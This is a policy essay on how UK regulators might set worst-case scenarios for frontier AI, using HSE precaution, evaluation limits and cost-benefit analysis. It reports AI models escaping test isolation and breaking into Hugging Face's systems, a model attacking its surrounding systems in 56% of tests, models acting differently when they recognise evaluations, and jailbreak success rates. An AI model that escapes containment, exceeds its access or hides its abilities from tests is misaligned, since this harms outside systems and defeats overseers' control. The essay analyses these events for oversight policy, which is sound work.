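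Counting how often models say they suspect a test may also miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely without ever mentioning a test. It also cites experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested, and the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction from model to model. A regulator therefore couldn't work out a correction for one model and apply it to the next. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

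This problem matters more for loss of control than for misuse. In a misuse scenario, the assessor already assumes that someone will use the model's abilities to cause harm, so good behaviour during a test doesn't change the assessment unless the model is also hiding what it can do. In a loss-of-control scenario, the harm depends on how the model would act on its own, and good behaviour in a test that it recognised is weak evidence of that.

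METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that finding out whether they had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, so outsiders could not do it with an ordinary test before release.

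### When models pass the tests

A difficult test puts an upper limit on estimates of a model's ability only while the model is failing it. AI companies used to cite biology tests on which models did worse than experts as evidence that the models were not dangerous. According to the METR post, models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the tests alone can't rule out much. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. These models could still score higher, but the test can no longer show that they know less than specialists.

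A passed test still shows the least the model can do, and a regulator might reasonably demand stronger safeguards on that basis. But the laboratory trial showed that this minimum applies only to the test, since a model that answers questions better than a virologist may not be much use to a beginner trying to grow a virus.

Harder tests help for a while, but according to the METR post, models seem to overtake experts on most new biology tests within months. This makes the tests more expensive than they look. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, so a trial is not obviously the more expensive option.

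### The test that reached real systems

Deriving a worst case from evaluations also assumes that the evaluations are safe. That assumption proved false in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and also reached other outside systems. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only and was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

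OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Good testing often requires this, as it did with gpt-oss, but developers then run their most thorough tests on the most dangerous version of a model, before they know how dangerous it is. Stronger elicitation produces a better estimate of the model's ability but also increases the harm it could do if it escapes.

A worst case for hacking usually starts with a criminal who obtains a released model. This incident involved neither a criminal nor a release, so an assessor who started from either would have missed it. In HSE's flammable liquid example, the assessor starts from the storage, which suggests a better approach. For a model under test, the equivalent of storage is the test environment: what it connects to, who monitors it, and how quickly someone can shut it down.

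The incident was arguably foreseeable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. It adds that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways OpenAI did not intend and its defences failed to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In HSE's terms, the company had moved from ignorance to uncertainty by the time of the breach, since it had evidence of the kind of failure that might occur.

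Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review leaves out most of the period in which the warning signs appeared, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of that period.

The incident shows that the models could defeat real defences, which tests on a simulated network can never fully establish. It was far from a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that the models could have caused one.

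### How far a result reaches

A capability result limits the estimated harm only for the model tested, with the tools and effort the testers used, at the date of the test. If people took part, the result also applies only to people like them. Applying it to a later model, a better-equipped attacker or a more skilled user requires a further argument.

There is sometimes a good reason to apply one model's test results to its successor. METR had judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a serious risk of automated AI research or of a model copying itself beyond anyone's control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found no change to its design, training incentives or access to tools that would undermine this judgement, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. The earlier result could therefore reasonably cover the new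 model. But this argument depends on each change being small and on the tests still working, and by the following June METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other measurements would let a regulator rely on test results more widely.

| Present limit | Measurement that would extend it |
|---|---|
| The laboratory trial used mid-2025 models | Repeat the trial regularly with current models |
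| It tested beginners | Run trials with trained scientists and experienced AI users |
| It tested separate tasks, with materials supplied | Test the whole process, using harmless substitutes |
| Cheating distorts measurements of software skill | Repair the flaws, add longer tasks, and publish results under each way of scoring |
| Models may recognise the test | Compare their behaviour in tests that they recognise and tests that they don't |
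| The test environment may fail | Test its isolation separately, and report attempts to escape |

The METR post proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests in between. A trial for every release would be impractical, because developers often allow only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Setting up that trial also took four people more than a year, though the next one should be quicker.

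This schedule is reasonable only if a developer can correct its mistakes. If a trial finds more uplift than expected from a closed model, the company can tighten the safeguards, and the public will have faced a higher risk for a few months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For such models, the trial should come before the release, or the regulator should assume a much larger margin.

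The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab may soon do some of this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK set it up partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If they pay the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from companies whose models the lab might have to test, so the lab would need firm rules on who chooses the tests and who can delay the results.

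## What makes a worst case plausible, and who decides

Even after testing, a regulator faces many possible harms that nobody has measured or can rule out. British guidance offers a standard for separating the harms that deserve controls from the fanciful ones, but it is far from settled who should apply it to AI. A developer, a government laboratory, the European Union or a minister could do so, and each has different reasons to misjudge which harms are plausible.

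### Good reason and mere possibility

HSE invokes precaution only where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. If nobody has yet seen the harm, ILGRA's guidance accepts either evidence from a similar activity or product, or a sound theoretical explanation, tested where necessary by peer review. The RPC, working from that guidance, ranks the possible grounds:

1. Evidence of the harm itself, such as recorded cases.
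2. Evidence that a similar activity, product or situation has caused harm.
3. A strong theoretical argument.

Ideally a department would offer all three. It may rely on theory alone where nothing better exists, for instance in a highly novel field such as frontier AI. The RPC also expects evidence of how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether it could be reversed. The RPC can give a proposal a red rating over its assessment of direct costs to business or effects on small firms, but it can only comment on precaution, and the department decides whether to follow that advice.

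The ranking is poorly suited to catastrophes, since there will never be recorded cases of human extinction to show an official. It also grades evidence by type and ignores quality, so one badly documented incident outranks a theory that has withstood years of criticism. Before Covid-19, health officials relied on excellent data on SARS, which led them to a scenario that was far too mild.

The philosopher Gregor Betz, in *What's the worst case?* (2010), distinguished two things people mean when they call an outcome possible. They may mean that someone has shown it is consistent with everything we know, or only that nobody has ruled it out. A burglar who has looked at a lock and seen no reason why he should fail has shown much less about whether it can be opened than one who has opened it.

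Betz, writing about climate forecasts, saw problems with relying on either meaning alone. Forecasters who count only outcomes shown to be possible will miss real dangers, while those who count everything they can't refute will include many dangers that aren't real. He wanted forecasters to keep the different kinds of possibility separate. Maximin then no longer gives a single answer, because the worst outcome shown to be possible may be much milder than the worst that nobody has ruled out.

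HSE's "good reason", such as a resemblance to a known hazard, is stronger than a failure to refute the harm but weaker than proof that the harm could happen.

The British government has used the weakest of these standards for AI. City AM's *No10* reports that an official paper for the 2023 AI safety summit found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. Experts in the Government Office for Science still thought such a threat highly unlikely, because the AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures and avoid being switched off. A claim that nobody can rule out may still have almost no support, so the paper's finding would not by itself meet HSE's test.

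### An attack on infrastructure

One possible worst case is that criminals or a hostile state use AI to break into the computers that run power stations, water supplies or public services. Smaller attacks of this kind have already happened. In November 2026, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

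A sceptical reviewer could question both claims. Investigators were still working on the case, and speed is only indirect evidence of AI. Reports may have risen partly because victims had started to look for AI.

However, other evidence points the same way. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) had told business leaders in April that new models were becoming able to do cyberattack work that once required rare expertise. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the AI Security Institute's tests first showed the length of hacking task a model could complete alone doubling every eight months. By February, the Institute put the doubling time at under five months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the eight-month rate and 5.3 times at a five-month rate.

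So the kind of evidence the RPC considers best exists for AI-assisted attacks on public services. Reviewers would disagree about how much worse such attacks could get. The government took services offline as a precaution, but payments continued and investigators found no evidence that the hackers had taken personal data. Before calling a national blackout lasting weeks plausible, a reviewer would want some evidence that attackers could enter many separately run systems and stop engineers from restoring them.

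The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

### An engineered pandemic

In this scenario, someone uses a model's help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Covid-19 is good evidence of the harm a pandemic can cause, wherever it comes from. The evidence on how much AI would help someone start one is weaker. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners, though it could easily have missed a large one.

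In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientifically trained members, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and is not known to have made anyone ill. Reviewers could draw opposite conclusions from this case about how dangerous a model would be. One might argue that willing attackers exist and only incompetence has held them back, so a model that gives good advice is very dangerous. Another might reply that the cult already had educated people but lacked practical experience, which a model can't easily supply.

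The theoretical argument also needs care, because steps that are each possible may not be possible together. Measles spreads extremely easily and Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects, but that doesn't show that one virus could do both. Betz's stricter standard would require someone to show that the steps are compatible, and an assessor who checks them one at a time could miss a conflict.

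Peer review is also awkward here. A complete explanation of how a biological attack would work is close to a set of instructions, so nobody should publish it for other scientists to criticise. Reviewers with security clearance would have to examine it in private, and the public would have to trust them. This favours a government body over a university or a company.

### Loss of human control

An AI system might act against its operators' wishes in a way they couldn't stop. OpenAI's models did something like this briefly in July 2026, when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. That is direct evidence for a small version of the scenario, in which people regained control and nobody died.

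Nobody has direct evidence for the severe version, in which people lose control permanently. Analogies with earlier technologies and with more intelligent species support opposite conclusions. That leaves only theory to judge by, and experts still disagree about the theory after weeks of debate.

ILGRA's wording gives little guidance on theories that divide competent reviewers. If a theory counts as sound only when most reviewers believe it, a sceptical majority could block precaution against a remote danger, even though HSE says a remote likelihood is enough. If only one reviewer has to be convinced, almost any theory will pass. A better approach would be to ask reviewers to judge each step separately: whether models could acquire the necessary abilities, whether they might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and whether people would notice in time. A reviewer can think the whole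 sequence very unlikely and still agree that each step has some support. The theory would fail if reviewers found a step with no support.

| Scenario | What has already happened | Severe version | What the severe version still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | An attack, probably AI-assisted, disrupts a ministry | Power, water and hospitals fail together for weeks | Evidence that attackers could keep many separate systems down |
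| Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemics kill millions, and models answer biology questions better than experts | An attacker with AI help starts a pandemic | Evidence that AI would turn a failed attempt into a successful one |
| Loss of control | Models escape a test and enter outside systems | People permanently lose control, or die out | Evidence that models would persist and that people couldn't stop them |

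The evidence is strongest for the attack on infrastructure and weakest for permanent loss of control, which would be the worst of the three. An official who used the RPC's ranking to choose between scenarios would therefore tend to choose the least severe. The ranking works better as a guide to how closely reviewers should examine each scenario. They should examine a severe scenario more closely if it rests on theory than if it rests on recorded cases, but they shouldn't reject it automatically.

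For all three, the table also shows how easily good evidence for a mild event can make a much worse one seem credible. On the stricter reading of HSE's test, each increase in severity needs its own support.

### How HSE settles a dispute

HSE makes decisions in six stages. It decides whether an issue is its responsibility, defines the issue, examines the options, adopts one, carries it out and later evaluates the result. It involves interested parties throughout and aims, as far as possible, for a decision they will support. Officials can return to an earlier stage, so an objection to the worst-case scenario can lead them to redefine the issue after they have begun to compare controls.

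When consensus failed, ministers or the Health and Safety Commission made the final decision. Under the 1974 Act, ministers had to consult employers' organisations before appointing three of the Commission's members and workers' organisations before appointing another three. People who created risks at work and people who faced them therefore both had a say in what the regulator assumed, and neither group could decide this alone. The Commission merged with HSE in 2008.

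Two features of this arrangement are missing for AI. HSE's inspectors have a legal right to enter workplaces and demand documents, so they don't rely on an employer's goodwill to learn what the hazard is. Workers also have unions to speak for them, but an AI catastrophe could harm anyone, and no organisation represents everyone.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers currently make most of these choices themselves. They know their models best, see the test results first, and can examine a model's training as well as its behaviour. But they also lose money when a scenario is severe enough to delay a release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control the risks. This leaves each company to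 decide what "adequately" means.

The conflict of interest can also lead companies to exaggerate danger, since calling a product powerful enough to end the world may impress investors. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote in September that the debate ranged from talk of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' public share offerings. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the truth is worse than a developer's grave warning.

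People within a company may also disagree. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. A company's managers determine whose opinion is reflected in its framework. HSE's answer is a sound procedure for selecting experts, but the managers have an interest in who is selected.

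Developers have no democratic authority, even if their motives are perfect. People who never agreed to bear the risk cannot vote out a company that judges it badly.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes part of the choice away from developers. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign.

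The code's chapter on safety names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

This prevents some of the omissions that critics have found in companies' own frameworks. A signatory can't leave out manipulation on the grounds that it understands the danger poorly, or loss of control on the grounds that it is hard to measure.

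But the code leaves the worst case open. Each company develops its own scenarios for the four risks and sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It must explain these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

The EU has more democratic authority than any company, because elected governments and the European Parliament passed the Act, but British voters elect neither. Britain could copy the list of compulsory risks on its own, which would be an easy way to stop developers from omitting the hardest scenarios.

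### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to want a mild scenario, but they usually see only what a company shows them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, should see more. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept them, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluation.

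Before the Hugging Face break-in, an evaluator working inside the company might have noticed the warning signs, which a test shortly before release could not have revealed. But the company can end evaluators' access, and evaluators who work beside its staff for months may come to share their assumptions. The company may also control what they publish. OpenAI, for example, approved the text of METR's reviews of gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

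Evaluators are good at establishing facts, such as what a model did in a test and whether the developer described it honestly. The Cabinet Office wants to support work like this, which it calls AI verification. A financial auditor can tell shareholders whether a company's accounts are accurate, but doesn't tell them how much risk to take with their money. Choosing a worst case for the whole country is a larger judgement than anyone has asked evaluators to make.

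### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is the nearest thing Britain has to an official expert on frontier AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because it is part of the state, it can also work with the intelligence agencies on dangers too sensitive to discuss in public.

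The Institute's expertise comes partly from the industry it examines. In May 2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who also advised the prime minister on AI and had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI. It would be hard to find experts on frontier models who have never worked for or with the companies that build them, and HSE faced the same difficulty with nuclear engineers. But the overlap is a reason to have someone outside the Institute check its assumptions.

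Access is a bigger problem. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. LBC reports that the government replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. By 12 October, after work with developers and the US government, the Institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models. Even if relations are now excellent, an official worst case would depend on companies' willingness to cooperate.

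The Institute is also less independent than HSE. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no board of its own on which employers, workers or the public could sit. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the Institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but is in a delicate position as demands for regulation grow. The Institute needs companies to hand over their models, which gives it some reason to avoid antagonising them.

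The Institute's accountability to Parliament has been patchy. In a letter published by Parliament, the chair of a committee studying AI and the future of work complained that the Institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### "Highly uncertain"

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and their letter was published the next day at his request (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this conclusion to MPs.

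Their main concern was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The fullest account of the evidence comes from Inc. Russia, a business news site. At Anthropic, the share of research work that Claude models led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the company's usual prices, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay in September, excluding shares.

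The letter explained how this could go wrong, even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake those systems miss could affect later models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders may find out late. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that, according to the letter, signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun.

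The directors acknowledged the limits of their evidence, including that many of the figures came from the developers themselves. Shortages of computing power or training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

Under the RPC's ranking, the letter's figures on automated research are direct evidence that part of the process is under way, while the step from there to a loss of control is theory. The theory is a reasonable causal hypothesis, because small teams face a similar problem when they try to check the work of much larger ones. The Straits Times also quotes the directors as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. That is weaker support, because a lack of proof of safety is not in itself a reason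 to expect harm.

The phrase "highly uncertain" is also hard to interpret, because it qualifies a claim that AI only "could" outpace control. The directors may have meant that this is a real possibility of unknown likelihood, which would be a clear case for HSE's method. Or they may have meant that they weren't sure it was possible at all, which is closer to the official paper of 2023. A minister choosing a worst case needs to know which they meant. The conclusion mentions "potentially significant consequences for harm" but doesn't estimate how large they could be, so it gives reason for concern about a hazard but doesn't provide a scenario.

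Burnham read the caveat about uncertainty to MPs, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office issued the same day, left it out and quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". People had similarly mistaken pandemic worst cases for predictions.

Published reactions mostly concerned politics. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects several. The Financial Times saw a significant shift by a prime minister for whom AI had seemed a side issue in July. Tom Ough, in UnHerd, thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long. Robert Booth, in The Guardian, saw a chance for Britain to shape the world's response. None of these comments examines whether the letter's evidence supports its conclusion, which a reviewer would ask under HSE's method.

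### What ministers have taken on

Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, telling governments and the public about risks, letting independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

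The firmest domestic measures deal with cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils.

Plans for loss of control are more tentative. In October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore covering it through the Bill and the wider regime, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. Officials were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually handle. The Institute's coming standards on monitoring, automated research and risk management will be voluntary, according to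 Inc. Russia.

Ministers have therefore gone furthest on the scenario with the best direct evidence, although the letter was mainly about the scenario with the least. That may be sensible, since better cyber defences would help against a runaway model as well as a criminal. But nobody has said publicly which worst case the measures are based on, so MPs can't judge whether the measures are strong enough.

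Ministers have the democratic authority that the other candidates lack, but they have conflicts of interest too. Burnham's committee is supposed to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers. People also move between government and the industry. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair raised concern that Matt Clifford, who chairs a government research agency and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had accepted a global lobbying role. The chair also asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

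No single person or body should define the worst case alone, and HSE's procedure suggests how to divide the work. Evaluators could establish what a model has done. The Institute could draft the scenarios and state whether each rests on direct evidence, analogy or theory, and whether anyone has shown the outcome to be possible. A panel that included people from outside AI, such as hospital managers and insurers, could challenge the drafts. A minister would then choose one scenario and defend the choice in Parliament.

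This would work only if the Institute had a legal right to examine models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A developer might respond by withholding its models from British customers, but an official worst case is of little use if the companies it concerns can decide what officials see. In November the prime minister wanted the letter published, but a future one might not, so the Institute would also need the right to publish its scenarios without a minister's permission.

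## How a worst case becomes a decision

After a minister chooses a scenario, someone still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Under HSE's approach, that spending should be proportionate to the risk, which depends partly on a likelihood that nobody knows. A regulator could justify stopping everything if it treated the worst case as certain, but it may never act if it waits for a reliable estimate of that likelihood.

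### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill one million people, that experts put its likelihood anywhere between 0.001% and 10%, and that a safeguard would halve it. Suppose also that the government values each death prevented at £2 million. All these figures are invented. The value of the safeguard is:

value = likelihood × share of the risk removed × deaths × value per death prevented

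| Likelihood | Expected deaths without the safeguard | Expected deaths prevented | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 5 | £10 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | £1 billion |
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | £100 billion |

A safeguard that costs less than £10 million is worth buying whichever expert is right, and one that costs more than £100 billion isn't worth buying even if the most worried expert is right. Most safeguards that a government or developer would seriously consider fall between these figures, where cost-benefit analysis can't settle the decision.

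A real assessment would use the current official value for a death prevented instead of £2 million. But doubling the value would double both ends of the range, and the top would still be 10,000 times the bottom. The gross disproportion test doesn't narrow the range either. If a cost became grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the limits would rise to £100 million and £1 trillion.

It helps to work backwards from a safeguard's cost to the likelihood that would justify it. In this example, the safeguard is worth £1 trillion multiplied by the likelihood, so one that costs £1 billion pays for itself if the likelihood is above 0.1%. Experts then only have to judge whether the likelihood is above or below 0.1%, and they may agree on that even if their estimates differ widely. The two medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, were both above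 0.1%, though they concerned a far worse event.

The example also assumes that everyone knows how well the safeguard works. If it might remove only 5% of the risk, the bottom of the range falls to £1 million. The effectiveness of a new AI safeguard may be as uncertain as the likelihood.

HSE doesn't rely on this sort of calculation alone. It treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, some as broadly acceptable, and those in between as tolerable, meaning that society will live with them for their benefits if it trusts that they are properly controlled. HSE also expects controls to meet at least relevant good practice, regardless of any risk estimate. It generally turns to further risk assessment where good practice doesn't exist or isn't good enough. Good practice is still missing or inadequate for most of frontier AI's dangers, and HSE has proposed numerical limits for only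 a few kinds of risk, such as fatal accidents.

### Four ways to choose without knowing the likelihood

The most cautious approach to spending is to adopt only safeguards that are worthwhile even at the lowest credible likelihood, which in the example means those costing up to £10 million. This is hard to call alarmist, and it favours measures that have other uses. A hospital that can keep working without its computers will also benefit during an ordinary power cut, and that benefit alone may cover the cost.

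The trouble with this rule is that the most sceptical expert sets the budget, so if that expert puts the likelihood at zero, the budget is zero. The budget also shrinks as each safeguard reduces the remaining risk. After one safeguard has halved the risk, a second that halves what remains is worth only £5 million at the lowest likelihood. A government following this rule would refuse to pay £6 million for the second safeguard, even though it would be worth £50 billion at the highest likelihood.

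A government could instead choose a measure that works acceptably well across the whole range. The next table compares three options, again with invented figures. Monitoring a model costs £200 million and halves the risk, while withholding the model costs £5 billion and cuts it by 90%. Each total is the cost of the measure plus the expected remaining deaths, valued at £2 million each.

| | Total at 0.001% | Total at 0.1% | Total at 10% |
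|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £20 million | £2 billion | £200 billion |
| Monitor the model | £210 million | £1.2 billion | £100.2 billion |
| Withhold the model | £5 billion | £5.2 billion | £25 billion |

Monitoring is the best option only in the middle column, but it is never absurd. It wastes £190 million if the risk is tiny and prevents 50,000 expected deaths if the risk is large. A government that wanted to waste no more than £1 billion and remove at least half the risk would choose monitoring.

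A different standard of what is acceptable would change the decision. Minimax regret favours withholding the model, because withholding is never more than about £5 billion worse than the best option, whereas monitoring can be £75 billion worse. So this method replaces an argument about likelihood with one about what the country is willing to lose. That is still progress, because ministers have more authority to decide what loss is acceptable than to decide how likely it is. The method fails where a partial measure achieves nothing, as when a company blocks nine of the ten routes by which a model could escape and the model escapes through the tenth.

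Regulators can avoid estimating likelihoods by matching the strength of the measure to the strength of the evidence. A sound theory might justify research and compulsory reporting, evidence from a similar system might justify compulsory testing, and recorded harm might justify restrictions on release. Companies and courts would probably accept such decisions readily.

But this method leads to weaker measures when less is known, whereas HSE's assumes a worse scenario. For a disaster that gives no warning, strong evidence would arrive too late. The method also rewards developers for testing less, because they will have less evidence against their models. A regulator could correct for that by treating a missing test as a bad result, in line with ILGRA's presumption that whoever creates a hazard should supply the information.

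The remaining method is to commit in advance to a measure that takes effect if a stated test result appears. It appeals to both camps because they expect different results. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of that result would expect a £5 billion measure to cost £100 million on average, and a worried expert gets the measure if the danger turns out to be real. Many developers have made such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common feature the commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place.

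An advance commitment relies on a test, and tests can understate what a model can do. Collman and colleagues suspect that researchers may have only a short time to detect a dangerous ability before a model learns to hide it. If tests detected eight out of ten equally dangerous models, a safeguard that halves the risk from each detected model would remove only 40% of the total risk. The safeguard may also not be ready when the test result arrives, and the company may drop the commitment once it becomes expensive.

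A government can use only the first two methods to decide what to do today. Matching measures to evidence and committing in advance both mean waiting for something to happen, but they can justify much more expensive measures when it does. A government could therefore buy the cheap safeguards now and commit to the expensive ones in advance. British law doesn't require developers to do either, so the best evidence on how these methods work comes from developers' voluntary decisions in 2026.

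### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits in advance not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules covered isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the files that make up the model. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow Astra's development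 until the right safeguards were in place.

Strictly, the rule applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI applied it to one that might have reached it. HSE takes the same step when it treats a suspected carcinogen as a proven one. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored full marks on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also produced an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a file. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have kept developing a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

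OpenAI then released Astra within days, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 4 September 2026). The company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. This choice seems to do acceptably across the range of scenarios, because ordinary customers got most of the benefit and a criminal would first have to defeat the safeguards.

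How hard that would be is less certain. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other layers of defence, including automatic filters and the ability to act against accounts, and the decision to release depended on those layers catching most of what the model let through.

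OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it. Astra may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

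The decision delayed parts of Astra's development and its release by several weeks. OpenAI also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers. The precaution against cyberattacks therefore slightly weakened the defence against them, which is the kind of side effect Sunstein describes.

OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. A company that spent £1 billion a year on such computing would therefore pay £200 million for monitoring. If monitoring halved the yearly risk of a disaster that killed a million people, it would pay for itself as long as the risk without it was above 0.02% a year. The £1 billion and the halving are both guesses, but on those figures monitoring looks cheap.

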